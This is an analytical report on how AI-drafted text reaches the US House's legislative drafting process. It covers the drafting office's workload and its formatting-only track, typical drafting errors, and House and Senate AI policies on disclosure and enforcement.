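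Gongwer, an Ohio legislative news service, claims that AI can cut the time needed to produce a polished draft of testimony or amendment language from hours to minutes. It says a human advocate still approves every word. These claims are marketing and don't show whether the resulting amendments work.

Some vendors sell AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. In *What High-Performing Government Affairs Teams Look Like in 2026* (2026), Quorum promotes agents that prepare lobbyists for meetings, record their dealings with lawmakers and write first drafts of policy messages. In spring 2026, Wilson wrote in *Keeping Pace*, a POPVOX Foundation newsletter for congressional staff, that lobbyists and advocacy groups were already using agents for outreach, policy monitoring and bill tracking. Wilson gave no figures and did not mention drafting bills.

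Adding drafting to such a system would not be hard. In an early experiment described by Stanford Law School, a language model read summaries of bills, classified each bill as relevant or not to a particular company and, if it was relevant, wrote a letter to the sponsor arguing for changes. A current model could also attach replacement text for the bill. An advocacy group could then send tailored amendments to many offices without anyone reading them first. None of the vendors or reporters cited here describes a group that has done this.

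### One draft from chatbot to bill

Suppose a trade association for grain elevators wants federal grants to prevent dust explosions. Its policy director asks Claude to draft a bill, changes the title and the dollar amount, and passes the file to an outside lobbyist. The lobbyist emails it to a House member's aide, who likes the idea and asks the drafting office to turn it into a bill. At each step, people answer truthfully what they are asked but volunteer nothing more.

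| Person | Knows the association supplied the text? | Knows a chatbot wrote it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy director | Yes | Yes |
| Outside lobbyist | Yes | Only if the director mentions it |
| Member's aide | Probably | Only if the lobbyist knows and mentions it |
| Drafting-office lawyer | Only if the aide explains | Only if the aide knows and explains, though the wording may raise suspicion |
| Other members and the public | Not from the bill | No |

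If the policy director never tells the lobbyist about any AI use, everyone who handles the draft afterward can truthfully deny knowing about it. The drafting office would then learn nothing by asking the aide and would have to rely on the text itself.

The aide may also use AI, as some congressional staff already do for amendments. An aide who used a chatbot to tidy up the association's definitions could honestly tell the drafting lawyers so and still leave them thinking that a person had written the rest.

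The lobbying firm's quarterly report would name the association, describe the grants, give the bill number and list the House as a chamber contacted, but it would not mention Claude. The report would help a reporter guess where the bill came from. But if the lobbyist sent the draft in early January, the report would not be due until April 20, perhaps well after the member introduced the bill.

### Faster drafting or unchecked text

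Arguably, AI changes only the speed and volume of outside drafting. Banks and other interest groups supplied text long before chatbots, often without the public's knowledge. An aide, a member and usually a drafting lawyer still handle a bill before the House sees it. The law professor Ryan Calo told McQue that young interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might improve on some of them, with senior staff checking the result in either case. This argument is convincing for a large trade association whose lawyers would otherwise have written the bill and can review the chatbot's draft.

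That argument is less convincing for groups without lawyers. Citigroup had the expertise to know what its paragraphs would do, which was partly why they caused concern, but a small campaign that asks a chatbot for a bill may not know what the text would do. Before chatbots, such a group would more likely have sent a memo. Now it may send what looks like a finished bill, and a busy aide may assume that someone with legal training has checked it.

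Monique Priestley, a Democrat in the Vermont House, told McQue that chatbots let people "think they have a lawyer in their pocket". Priestley worries that a lobbyist could take AI-drafted text straight to a committee chair and that it could pass without any lawyer having read it, but did not know of a case. The risk is probably lower in the US House, where nearly all bills go through the drafting office, but bills on the formatting-only track skip legal review there too. A larger volume of drafts could also leave the lawyers less time for each one, which could reduce quality.

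Dustin Perchal, who leads advocacy work at the ALS Association, uses Quorum's assistant alongside general AI tools and has caught each of the general tools giving wrong information at some point. This account comes from Quorum, which benefits from doubts about its competitors, but Perchal attributes the errors to the complexity of the issues, and that explanation also applies to bill drafting. A volunteer drafting a first bill might not know the subject well enough to notice such errors, as Perchal did.

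The argument that AI has changed who can draft a bill is therefore strongest for small groups and volunteers, who are also the least likely to file lobbying reports. A national trade association can easily spend more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, so its name and issues will appear in the public record. A local group that writes a bill with a free chatbot and emails it to its representative may never have to file anything.

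## What happens when unlabelled AI text reaches the drafting lawyers

The aide in the grain-elevator example has to decide how much legal help to ask for when sending the association's draft to the drafting office. In a full legal review, a lawyer who specializes in the subject works through the text and may rewrite all of it. If the aide asks only for formatting, the office changes the layout and leaves the wording alone.

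### Full legal review

Even if a draft looks finished, the lawyer would still need to ask the aide policy questions, such as which agency should award the grants or whether an elevator with a record of safety violations could apply.

According to a statement reproduced by Budget Counsel, a reference site on the federal budget, the office tries to avoid drafting errors and future litigation "to the extent possible within existing time constraints". Those constraints are tight. By Burke's figures, the office prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments in the 118th Congress. That is about 760 documents for each of the 68 attorneys it had in 2024, or three every two working days, though many were presumably short or close to earlier versions.

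The workload is also uneven. In March 2025, Burke told a House roundtable that three attorneys were handling all health-financing legislation for 435 members (transcript in Committee on House Administration, *Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation*, 2025).

### The formatting-only track

At the same roundtable, Burke said that not even a paralegal reviews text on this track. The office only converts it into XML, the structured file format used for bills. Burke compared ordinary drafting to fine dining and said some clients want Taco Bell, but he acknowledged that quality would suffer.

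An aide could therefore ask ChatGPT for a bill, send the answer for formatting and get back a file that looks as if a lawyer had spent days on it. The sponsor could then introduce it without any lawyer having read it. The next people to read it closely might be proofreaders at the Government Publishing Office, which prints bills. Hugh Halpern, the office's director, told the roundtable that they catch problems such as a name spelled two ways or a dollar amount with the wrong number of digits. Their job does not include judging policy choices, such as whether a tax credit should have been a grant.

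Halpern wanted to let members skip this proofreading at introduction for bills from the drafting office, because a backlog had exceeded 1,000 measures in nine of the year's first twelve weeks. He reasoned that somebody had, in theory, already looked at those bills. That would not be true of bills from the formatting-only track, so the House would need a way to exclude them from the exemption.

Nobody has publicly identified an AI-drafted bill that was introduced by this route, but some may have been, because readers cannot tell which bills skipped review or which of those a chatbot wrote. Representative Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, asked whether the office could print formatting-only bills on different colored paper, and Burke replied that confidentiality ruled it out.

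Representative Mike Carey, an Ohio Republican, said such bills "are not going to pass anyway". Morelle said he would not assume that. Carey's view fits Halpern's statement that nine out of ten introduced measures receive no further action of their own. But participants at the roundtable also heard that members intend many bills as amendments to larger legislation already moving through Congress. A clause that was not reviewed at introduction could appear months later in one of those larger bills, although the drafting office would probably get another chance to read it then. Burke hoped that committees would also check quality.

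### Three reported errors

The Next Web relays three kinds of mistake that people familiar with the office described to Politico. The clauses below are invented, but each could appear in the grain-elevator bill.

**The wrong kind of tax benefit.** Wade Ballou, the former head of the office, said AI has trouble telling whether money should be a "tax credit, tax deduction, tax exclusion or a grant". Suppose the association asks for up to $10,000 in federal help with dust-control equipment, and the chatbot writes:

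> There shall be allowed as a deduction the cost of dust-control equipment, not to exceed $10,000.

The clause reads well, but a deduction only reduces a business's taxable income. At the 21 percent corporate rate, it saves the elevator at most $2,100. Businesses can usually deduct equipment costs anyway, at once or over several years, so the clause might add almost nothing. A credit would cut the tax bill itself by up to $10,000. An exclusion would leave some income untaxed, such as a state payment toward the equipment. A grant would help even an elevator that owed no tax, but it would need funding and an agency to run it. TaxProf Blog points out that congressional staff were confusing these options long before generative AI.

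**A definition that leaves people out.** A person who works with the office gave Politico the example of a bill that defines a state as only the 50 states:

> The term "State" means each of the 50 States.

If the bill awards its grants to states, neither the District of Columbia nor a tribal nation can apply. This matters little to the District when the grants are for grain elevators, but the same definition in a health bill could exclude its residents from a program. A drafter might list tribal nations separately instead of adding them to the definition of "state", because other parts of the bill may give states duties or funding formulas that make no sense for a tribe. The sponsor may also have meant to cover only the 50 states, and the drafter can't tell from the clause whether the omission was deliberate.

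**A wrong citation.** Asked to extend an existing program, a chatbot might produce:

> Section 12(b) of the Grain Safety Act of 1998 is amended by striking "2027" and inserting "2032".

If the act has no section 12(b), or that section does not contain "2027", the instruction cannot be carried out, and anyone who looks up the law will see the problem. It is worse if section 12(b) contains "2027" as the end date of another program, because the bill would then extend the wrong program without any visible fault. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, told Politico that incorrect references were "a guaranteed way of introducing thousands of bugs into our legal system".

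### Whether it would help the lawyer to know

The office has not published a separate procedure for drafts that a client identifies as AI-written. Still, a lawyer who knew that a chatbot had written a draft would probably treat its odd parts differently. A strange definition in an experienced lobbyist's draft may result from months of negotiation, so a careful lawyer would ask before changing it. If a chatbot produced the same definition from a one-line request, there may be no reason to preserve it. The lawyer could ask for the original request or a plain description of the policy, and draft from that.

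Careful review should catch most of the three errors even without a warning that AI wrote the text. A lawyer amending an old law has to read that law, whoever wrote the amendment. Tax specialists know to ask whether the sponsor wants a credit or a deduction, and the office's drafting guide includes the question of what counts as a state. For a lawyer with enough time, knowing that AI wrote the text would mainly make the review faster.

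Details that look deliberate are harder cases. Suppose the chatbot gave the elevator bill a $5,000 penalty and a two-year deadline because bills often have such things. Neither is a legal mistake, so the lawyer might reasonably assume that the sponsor chose them, while the aide might assume that the association did. If the lawyer knew that the text came from a chatbot, they would have a reason to ask whether anybody had chosen these figures.

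Warning the lawyers that a draft contains AI text would make no difference on the formatting-only track. Lawyers who came to expect warnings might also review drafts without one less carefully, including those where the aide did not know about the AI.

### Does repair take longer than drafting afresh?

*Congressional Lawyers Buried Under AI-Generated Legislation* (Charles, 2026) reprints the opening of the Politico story. In it, one person who has advised the office's staff on AI says that repairs take longer than drafting from scratch. Gizmodo wrongly attributed that claim to a congressional staffer. Politico's eight current and former officials made the weaker claim that AI was forcing the lawyers to spend significantly more time reviewing and rewriting proposals.

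No timing data support the adviser's claim. Burke's published figures cover requests, bills and amendments, but not hours. A fair test would compare the hours lawyers spend on requests that arrive with an AI draft and on similar requests that arrive with only a description of the policy. The office would first have to know which drafts were written with AI.

The client may insist on keeping the wording of a bad draft, perhaps because several groups have already agreed to it, or each clause may look just good enough to be worth fixing. Otherwise, the lawyer can throw the draft away and should lose only the time it took to find out that it was bad.

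Suppose drafting the elevator bill from a memo would take six hours: two to settle the policy and four to write the text. If the lawyer first spends two hours on the chatbot's version before abandoning it, the bill takes eight hours. If the chatbot's version needs only a few corrections, the bill might take three, and nobody may ever mention that AI was involved. The people Politico interviewed would be much more likely to remember the first case than the second.

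Even so, the claim is believable, because Burke has described similar trouble with text that people wrote. At the March 2025 roundtable, he said that the House receives a lot of text from outside groups and that it "can be some of the hardest to draft". The House Appropriations Committee's *Budget Hearing* (2026) lists him as a witness on March 17, 2026, and The Next Web quotes his testimony: "In the near term, we are bracing for AI to expand our workload." He added that text from outside entities often takes significantly longer to review and revise, whether a human or a computer produced it. So at least part of the delay comes from working out what somebody else's text is supposed to do, which was already a problem before chatbots. His remark about AI is a forecast and doesn't measure the effect so far.

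Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told McQue that a language model could speed up writing a first draft. This is compatible with the drafting office's complaints, because a model may save the aide an afternoon on a bill but add an afternoon to the lawyer's work on it.

### The workload figures

The 72 percent rise in requests that Politico cited comes from Burke's 2025 testimony and covers only the first 60 days of the 119th Congress, which began in January 2025. Gizmodo's article at one point presents the figure as a comparison of 2025 with two years earlier, which makes it sound like a rise for the whole year. Burke's 2026 testimony, as reported by The Next Web, puts the rise over the first 13 months at 5.7 percent. If both testimonies count requests in the same way, subtracting the 60-day figures from the 13-month figures gives the middle row of this table.

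| Requests to the drafting office | 118th Congress | 119th Congress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| Rest of the first 13 months | 18,708 | 17,616 | −6% |
| First 13 months in total | 21,979 | 23,239 | +5.7% |

After the first 60 days, the office received fewer requests than it had two years before. Much of the early surge was probably work that arrived sooner than usual. Members also introduced 39 percent more bills in the first 60 days than in the same period of the previous Congress, and some of these may have been old bills that they refiled quickly.

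Neither figure separates AI-drafted requests from the rest. The later decline suggests that chatbots didn't cause a flood of additional requests, because such an increase should have continued through the year as more staff took up the tools. The requests themselves may still have changed, since a ten-page chatbot draft and a two-line email each count as one. The figures also stop about six months before Politico's story.

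The number of lawyers has grown faster than the number of requests. The office had 68 attorneys in 2024 and 78 in 2025, a 15 percent increase. The share with less than ten years of service rose from 40 percent in 2018 to 58 percent in Burke's latest figures. Burke said at the roundtable that training a lawyer in a field as complicated as health financing can take years, and experienced colleagues have to do it on top of their own drafting. If the lawyers are more stretched than before, harder requests and time spent on training are likelier reasons than the number of requests. AI could be making some requests harder, but these figures don't measure how much.

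### What confidentiality prevents

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel strictly applies its duty of confidentiality, which comes from section 281a of title 2 of the U.S. Code. In an archived statement, the office says it will not even reveal that someone asked for help unless the member or the member's staff indicates otherwise. Burke told the roundtable that the number of requests from a particular member is also confidential.

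The office therefore cannot warn one member that a rival's bill contains the same faulty clause from a chatbot, or confirm to a reporter that a bill arrived as AI-generated text. It can publish totals, as Burke does for requests and amendments. A total for the formatting-only track would probably not identify any client either.

The drafting lawyers' duty of confidentiality should make it easier for an aide to tell them about using a chatbot, since the aide has little reason to fear that they will reveal it. The aide might still stay quiet out of embarrassment or because the member's office forbids the use of AI.

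### The office's own use of AI

Accounts seem to conflict on which AI tools the lawyers themselves may use. Charlotte Lee, who helped design software for the office, told Politico that the lawyers cannot use commercially available AI. Representative Luna went further in June, saying that the office was prohibited from using AI. But according to The Next Web, Burke's 2026 testimony describes a group of staff evaluating Microsoft Copilot, a commercial product, with the House's authorization, for work such as legal research.

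Lee may have meant public chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Catherine Szpindor, then the Chief Administrative Officer, distinguished these from Copilot at the roundtable, saying that Copilot runs entirely inside the House's secure Microsoft system. The difference matters to lawyers with a duty of confidentiality, because pasting a member's draft into a public chatbot would send it to an outside company. It is also possible that only the evaluation group has access. Neither Lee's remark nor Burke's testimony, as reported, suggests that the lawyers write bills with Copilot.

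Luna's statement was too broad, because the office already runs one AI tool. The Comparative Print Suite, which the House introduced in 2022, shows how a bill would change existing law. It uses natural language processing (software that analyzes ordinary written language) to interpret an instruction such as "strike '2027' and insert '2032'", find the provision and display the result. If it can't place a change with confidence, it returns an error. Hershowitz told Politico that this is why "there's no hallucinations".

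The suite can therefore catch some citation errors. It should reject the invented amendment above if section 12(b) does not exist. If the section exists but concerns another program, the suite would display the change correctly, and a person would have to notice the mistake. The suite would not help with the deduction, which is a clear change to the law.

Representative Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican, suggested at the roundtable that an internal AI model could check whether the law had changed since a member last introduced a bill. Burke answered that Congress might have created a similar program elsewhere in the meantime, making the old bill pointless even if every amendment in it still worked as an instruction. A lawyer who knows the field would be more likely to catch this than a tool that checks each instruction separately.

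The House is still developing the suite. In a 2026 progress report, McCumber, the Clerk of the House, said the team would survey users later in the year to decide what to improve. The Senate has a pilot version, according to the Congressional Data Coalition, which works on access to legislative data. The coalition also reports that a joint study by the Clerk and the drafting office has proposed a simple editor that would let members' staff change the non-legal text of a draft themselves, leaving the legal wording to the lawyers.

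### The Congressional Research Service test

Congress's best-documented test of generative AI on legislation involved summarizing bills, which is a different task from drafting them. Legis1, a congressional news and data service, reports that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) tested six large language models over two years and had them produce 3,000 bill summaries. Fewer than 3 percent met CRS standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. CRS director Karen Donfried discussed the test at a House hearing on June 25, 2026.

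The result is hard to interpret because neither Legis1 nor the hearing extracts published by the Committee on House Administration name the models or give a separate score for each. Language models improved a great deal over those two years, so a single figure for all six could hide a much better result for the newest. A summary could presumably also fail for being badly organized, even if every fact in it was right, and there is no figure for how often a human analyst's first draft would pass. The test is good evidence that the service could not publish those models' output unedited, but much weaker evidence of how often a current model would get the law wrong when drafting a bill.

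The service planned a more useful comparison for fiscal year 2027, a 12-month evaluation of ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Copilot. Meanwhile, Donfried told Bice, the service was breaking summary writing into steps to see where AI could help. One candidate step was identifying bills headed for a floor vote, so that analysts know which to summarize first.

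## What House rules allow and require

House rules probably allow an aide to use ChatGPT for the first draft of a bill, and no published House rule requires the aide to tell anyone. The main reported limit is that staff may not use AI to finalize legislation.

Outsiders cannot be certain of this because neither chamber publishes its AI policy or a list of approved tools, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. Most of what the public knows comes from summaries by the Committee on House Administration, which approved the House policy, and from The Washington Post, which obtained internal documents from both chambers.

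### ChatGPT Plus and the warning about drafts

The House started with a trial in April 2023, when the Chief Administrative Officer (CAO) began giving staff free access to ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of the chatbot, in return for regular reports on how they used it. More than 200 staffers from about 150 offices took part, according to deputy CAO Clocker's testimony to the committee, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). In June 2023, after the CAO secured changes to ChatGPT's terms and conditions, the committee approved the tool for research and evaluation with non-sensitive data only. Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat did not meet the House's requirements.

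The House Digital Service, a team in the CAO's office, issued guidance on the risks of AI tools. *Unleashing Efficiency*, by the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation, reproduces it. The guidance told offices to treat any text they gave to an AI tool as if they had released it to the public. A chatbot that received part of a draft bill might later repeat it to somebody else. The guidance therefore barred offices from sharing internal or sensitive documents, specifically including draft legislation, with these tools.

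Yet a December 2023 committee report described AI tools that offices used for bill drafting, among other tasks, according to FedScoop's *Chief Administrative Officer working on guidance, training for congressional AI use*. The report is compatible with the 2023 guidance if staff described a policy and asked for text without pasting in an existing draft. Under the guidance, an aide could apparently have asked ChatGPT for a bill offering grants to grain elevators, but could not have pasted in the trade association's version. This distinction would be hard to maintain in practice, because an aide who edited the chatbot's answer and wanted it to check the changes would have to give it a draft of legislation.

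In February 2024 the CAO stopped paying for ChatGPT Plus. Offices could still buy it themselves, and their staff no longer had to report their use, according to the Committee on House Administration (2024). The CAO hoped that dropping the reports would encourage more people to use the tool. The trial's reporting requirement is the closest the House is known to have come to a general duty to report AI use, but it covered only participants, and the CAO's team anonymized their reports before sharing them. A drafting lawyer could not have used the reports to identify which bills contained AI-drafted text.

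### The five guardrails

On March 19, 2024, the committee held a private roundtable on how much authority the House might give to AI. The head of the drafting office, other House officials and outside experts took part. The committee then published five "guardrails": human oversight, clear policies, testing, transparency and disclosure, and education.

The guardrail on transparency calls for "considerations for disclosing when AI has contributed to legislative drafting". It does not specify who should disclose, to whom, or how much AI help would count. An office could consider disclosure, decide against it and still claim to have followed the guardrail. The Committee on House Administration described all five guardrails as general principles that offices could apply to their own practices, and attached no penalties to them. Still, the committee had recognized the issue more than two years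 before Politico's story.

The committee also disclosed its own use of AI. According to a footnote to the guardrail, people wrote the document's early drafts, an AI tool helped with clarity and concision partway through, and people handled the later reviews and approvals.

### The House AI policy

The Committee on House Administration asked the Chief Administrative Officer (CAO) for an AI policy in August 2023. House Information Technology Policy 8 took effect on August 28, 2024, and the two offices announced it on September 19 in the committee's *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024). Under the policy, staff can propose new tools or uses, which the CAO reviews and sends to the committee for approval, according to Nextgov's *House of Representatives adopts baseline policy for AI use* (2024).

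In its final report on the 118th Congress, the Committee on House Administration said the policy lists permitted and prohibited uses and requires House users to protect House and member data. The committee gave two examples of how the House had applied the policy: faster approval for AI that supplements assistive technology, and a ban on using deepfakes (realistic fake images) without the owner's permission. It did not describe any rule about drafting bills, and the information on that subject comes from the press.

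| Rule | Basis |
|---|---|
| House users must protect House and member data | Official summary |
| Deepfakes are off limits | Official summary, which mentions the owner's permission, and The Washington Post |
| The House must review the policy at least once a session | Official summary |
| AI may help write legislation but may not finalize it | The Washington Post |
| Staff may not enter constituent information into a chatbot | The Washington Post |
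| AI may not make personnel decisions | The Washington Post |
| An office needs its own AI policy to get Copilot | The Washington Post |

The Post's account is good evidence because its reporters had the internal documents. But its paraphrase may leave out a definition or an exception, which matters for a word as vague as "finalize".

The House holds one session a year, so it should have reviewed the policy in both 2025 and 2026. No revised version appears to be public as of December 2026. The House may have reviewed the policy and kept it, changed it without an announcement, or missed a review. In August 2026, the Post described the ban on using AI to finalize legislation as part of "current House guidance." The ban therefore applied then, but it is unclear whether it was in the original policy.

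### What "finalize" could mean

According to the Post, AI may help write a bill but may not be "the last hand on it". This seems to require at least that a person approve the text, but how closely that person must read it is less clear. An aide who skims ChatGPT's draft of the grain-elevator bill and sends it on has approved it in some sense, even if the aide doesn't know whether a deduction would help the elevators.

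The guardrail on human oversight suggests a stricter standard, because it leaves important decisions to "human experts who can interpret AI outputs" and understand their limitations. An aide who doesn't know tax law would not meet that standard for a tax bill, though a drafting lawyer would. But the guardrails came before the policy, and the House may not have meant them to define the policy's terms.

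When a bill becomes final also matters. Introduction is the most natural point, since the sponsor can't correct the bill after that. On this reading, an aide can start with a chatbot's draft as long as a person settles the text before introduction. The order of the work then matters more than the amount of AI-drafted text. Suppose a drafting lawyer rewrites the whole elevator bill, and the aide then asks Claude to shorten the definitions before the sponsor introduces it. Claude may have changed only a few lines, but if nobody checks them, no person has settled the final text.

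The formatting-only track is harder to classify, because the last person to handle the file may not have made any decisions about its wording. If the aide has not read the draft carefully either, a chatbot has effectively written the final bill. The rule seems meant to prevent this, but an aide could argue that it was enough to send the text to the office and get the sponsor's approval.

If a trade association finished a bill with Claude and a House aide introduced it unchanged, the aide may not have used AI. According to the committee's summary, the policy covers House users working with AI tools in the House environment, so it probably does not apply to the association. The bill would violate the ban on finalizing legislation with AI only if the ban covers how a text was written as well as what staff do with it.

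### Copilot and the approved tools

The House has encouraged staff to use AI while limiting what they may do with it. NOTUS reported that the rules the House adopted in January 2025 directed the committee, the CAO and other administrative offices to continue integrating AI into House operations. That summer the House bought 6,000 Copilot licenses, and offices could sign up for access starting in January 2026. Microsoft began training staff in February, according to Wilson's *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Officials later extended the deal even though many licenses were unused.

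Copilot suited the House because the House already used Microsoft software, and officials considered Copilot a more secure way to keep congressional work in one system. Copilot also refuses some political requests, and the Post quotes a reply in which it declined to write criticism of parties or politicians. No comparable block on bill drafting is publicly known.

By June 2026 the House had also approved ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to Tews's *Can Congress Use AI?* (2026), an interview with Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation. The Post gave the same list in August and reported that more tools were under review. Neither list includes Grok, although Representative Luna told the Post that many staff use it and that she prefers it to other chatbots. Staff who use an unapproved chatbot for official work could break the rules even if the task is harmless.

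Wilson testified in 2026 that reviews of new technology often take more than a year and that some requests never receive a formal answer. Staff who want a new tool may be tempted to use it without approval, especially if it is free and they can open it in a browser. Clocker warned offices in 2024 that being able to reach a tool online did not mean the House had authorized it.

The House is also working on its own tools. In July 2026 it opened a secure environment where staff can build applications, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Subcommittee on Modernization & Innovation Announces Launch of House AI Innovators Pipeline* (2026). The same day, Representative Bice asked for money to develop My Intelligent Assistant, or "Mia", an AI agent with access to data across the House. The committee's *Chairwoman Bice Requests Funding for House AI Agent* (2026) describes Mia as a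 way to find information, interact with House systems and help with essential tasks.

### Can staff enter unpublished drafts?

Public evidence does not show whether the 2023 ban on entering draft legislation still applies. The Post reports that staff may not enter "sensitive material such as constituent information". An unpublished bill could also count as sensitive, because it might reveal a member's negotiating position or give a lobbyist early notice of a tax change.

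However, there are good reasons to think the House has relaxed the ban, at least for Copilot. The original concern was that a public chatbot might reveal the text, but Copilot runs inside the House's secure Microsoft system. It would also be odd to let staff use AI to help write a bill but forbid them to enter the bill's text. The Republican aide who writes appropriations amendments with Copilot is entering or creating unpublished text there, though one aide's practice is weak evidence of what the rules permit.

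The answer is less clear for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The House may approve a tool for only some kinds of information, as it did with ChatGPT Plus in 2023, so approval does not necessarily mean that an aide can paste in anything. It may also matter whether the aide uses an account that the House has reviewed or a personal one, but the published summaries do not cover this.

### Whether staff have to disclose AI use

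No published House rule, ethics rule or mailing rule requires staff to tell the member they work for, the drafting office or the public that AI helped write a bill. The reasons differ for each of the three.

The House leaves relations between members and their staff largely to the members. In his 2024 testimony, Clocker said it would be up to each member to "understand and prescribe" how much the office used generative AI. Members cannot do this well without knowing how their staff use it. But this responsibility does not itself require aides to volunteer the information, though the member's office policy may.

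The closest thing to a rule on telling the drafting office about AI use is the 2024 guardrail, which calls only for "considerations". The published summaries of the later policy do not show that this became a requirement. If a lawyer asked whether a chatbot had written a draft, an aide would have good practical reasons to answer honestly, but no known AI rule requires the aide to raise the subject.

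*The House of Representatives Communications Standards Manual* (House Communications Standards Commission, 2024) is available in full and sets the rules for communications with the public, including official mail, email, text messages and advertising. Members must make clear that mass communications come from an official source and state who paid for television and radio advertisements and mass postal mail. They also need an opinion from the commission before sending most unsolicited messages to 500 or more people. The manual bans visual misrepresentations of other people, including deepfakes, but does not require anyone to disclose AI-written text.

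In March 2024 the commission approved a review of the standards that AI might affect, but the edition that took effect on May 2 still does not require disclosure of AI-written text, and no later edition appears to be public. Such a requirement would probably apply to a newsletter about the grain-elevator bill but not to the bill itself.

The House Ethics Committee's guidance on deepfakes covers only fake images, video and sound. Its 2020 memo, which Election Law Blog quotes, warns that members and staff may violate the House's Code of Official Conduct if they post "audio-visual distortions intended to mislead the public". A bill does not name its drafter, so a sponsor who introduces AI-drafted text without comment has not made a false claim about who wrote it. If the sponsor lied about who wrote it, the problem would be the lie, not a failure to follow an AI disclosure rule.

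The unpublished House AI policy could contain a disclosure requirement that summaries of it omit, but this seems unlikely. The Post obtained internal policies for an article about how little oversight there was of AI in Congress, and it would probably have reported a disclosure rule that staff were ignoring. Instead, it reported that having AI write legislative materials was not against House rules, and that the Luna aide's only mistake was leaving Claude's name in the text.

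### What individual offices decide

Clocker suggested in 2024 that the House could write a model AI policy for offices to adapt, as it already offered a model employee handbook. Offices have since taken different approaches. Wilson told Tews that some members with a background in technology had fully adopted AI, while others had banned it completely. A former senior Republican staffer told the Post that his office paid for both ChatGPT and Claude and had "a free-for-all".

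Offices with strict rules may feel at a disadvantage. A Republican press secretary in one such office complained to the Post that others could produce more op-eds, and said "we could churn out so many" with fewer restrictions. The same pressure could apply to bills, since an office that lets staff generate first drafts can respond to more requests from constituents and outside groups. An office's disclosure policy would also bind only its own staff, so a cosponsor's staff might have no such policy to follow.

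Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has one of the few office AI policies that the press has described in detail. She wanted to allow new tools without "absolute schlock showing up in my memos". Her staff may use AI to "enhance and streamline" their work but not to generate "final products" such as floor speeches. They must be trained and may not upload personal information about constituents or the senator. The office also does unannounced spot checks.

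This policy goes further than the House's reported rules because it includes spot checks on whether staff follow it. But the published description does not include a duty to label AI-assisted drafts. It also leaves some doubt about whether the policy covers bills, because an aide could argue that a draft for the Senate's legislative lawyers is not a final product, even if AI wrote every line. The spot checks might reveal the AI use to the senator, but not to the lawyers.

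The POPVOX Foundation offers offices a free template, *Generative AI Use Policy*. It bars staff from letting AI replace human judgment on policy positions, voting decisions or the final editing of public-facing content, and from entering "draft legislation not yet public" into AI tools. Under the template, staff must check AI output for mistakes, including incorrect citations, and are responsible for whatever they produce or approve. Its suggested uses include research, newsletters and talking points, but not bill drafting.

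The template does not require staff to disclose AI use. They must report suspected misuse and are encouraged to share useful techniques with colleagues, but neither provision requires an aide to disclose using an approved chatbot for a permitted task. The aide could sign the policy, ask ChatGPT to write the grain-elevator bill from a short public description, check the result and send it to the drafting office without telling anyone that ChatGPT wrote it.

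The earlier guide that the foundation wrote with the Foundation for American Innovation came closer. It recommended that offices experiment as long as they were "transparent about AI's use" and their leaders could monitor it. This advice was separate from the House guidance that the guide reproduced, and it did not specify whom offices should tell about their use of AI.

### Enforcement

According to The Washington Post, staff who break the House's AI rules could lose access to AI tools, be suspended or dismissed, or be fined and imprisoned. But nobody the newspaper asked knew of a case in which the House or Senate had formally disciplined a staffer, and a spokesperson for the CAO would not comment on possible enforcement. The House may have handled cases privately, though people familiar with its operations were not aware of any action by the CAO.

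The House relies heavily on staff to report colleagues or themselves. This is a poor way to detect AI-drafted text because the person who used the chatbot may be the only one who knows. The CAO has some other information, such as network traffic. Internal scans of it once suggested that up to a quarter of House staff regularly used generative AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation. But neither traffic nor a paid subscription shows whether staff used the tool for a bill.

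Many violations may be accidental. Most staffers told the Post that they did not know the rules. The aide who built a contacts database in a personal Claude account knew that constituent data was off limits but was unsure about the rest. Wilson testified that staff in every training session she had given on Capitol Hill were unsure what they were allowed to do. The CAO's AI Center of Excellence, which was supposed to coordinate the House's work on AI, had operated without dedicated staff or funding.

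It would be hard to punish an aide fairly for finalizing a bill with AI. The CAO would need evidence of who or what made the last changes, and would have to show that the aide's approval was inadequate under a rule that the public cannot read and many staff do not know. Misuse of constituent data would be much easier to prove, since a chat log containing a constituent's name and address would show the violation directly.

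### How the Senate differs

The Senate has approved fewer tools than the House but appears to be clearer about what information staff may enter. In 2023 it allowed ChatGPT, Bard and Bing Chat for research and evaluation with non-sensitive data. In October 2025 it created two tiers, one for non-sensitive data and another for official Senate data. Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT became the first tools in the second tier in 2026, according to FedScoop. A Senate notice suggested Copilot for work that included "drafting and editing documents" but did not mention bills.

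The Senate's list of approved AI tools does not include Claude. Chen (2026), in *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned*, relays an NPR report that the Senate also bars AI agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, that can access internal drives or email on their own. The House, by contrast, is considering funding an agent connected to its own data. House and Senate aides working together on identical bills may therefore have to follow different rules, since only the House aide could use Claude for official work.

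The Senate's AI policy is also unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether it requires disclosure.

### Who publishes a list of AI uses

The Committee on House Administration has written that it required public disclosure of AI "use cases", the tasks for which an organization uses AI. Only some of the organizations it oversees publish their lists. Its October 2024 report (Committee on House Administration, 2024) links to lists from the Government Publishing Office, the Library of Congress, the Smithsonian Institution and the Clerk of the House, but marks those of the Chief Administrative Officer, the Architect of the Capitol and the Capitol Police "For internal use only".

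The House AI policy requires the House to keep an inventory of AI uses, but the committee's summary does not say that the whole inventory must be public. The published reports have no separate list for the drafting office. They list the Comparative Print Suite, which that office uses, among the Clerk's uses.

Members' offices do not appear to have to publish their own lists of AI uses. The CAO has collected examples from them, and the committee published an early inventory based on the ChatGPT Plus trial. But the committee's December 2024 report covers these uses in a single entry under the CAO, "Varied Member, Committee, and Leadership Use Cases". The entry does not identify which offices use AI or whether any of them use it for bills.

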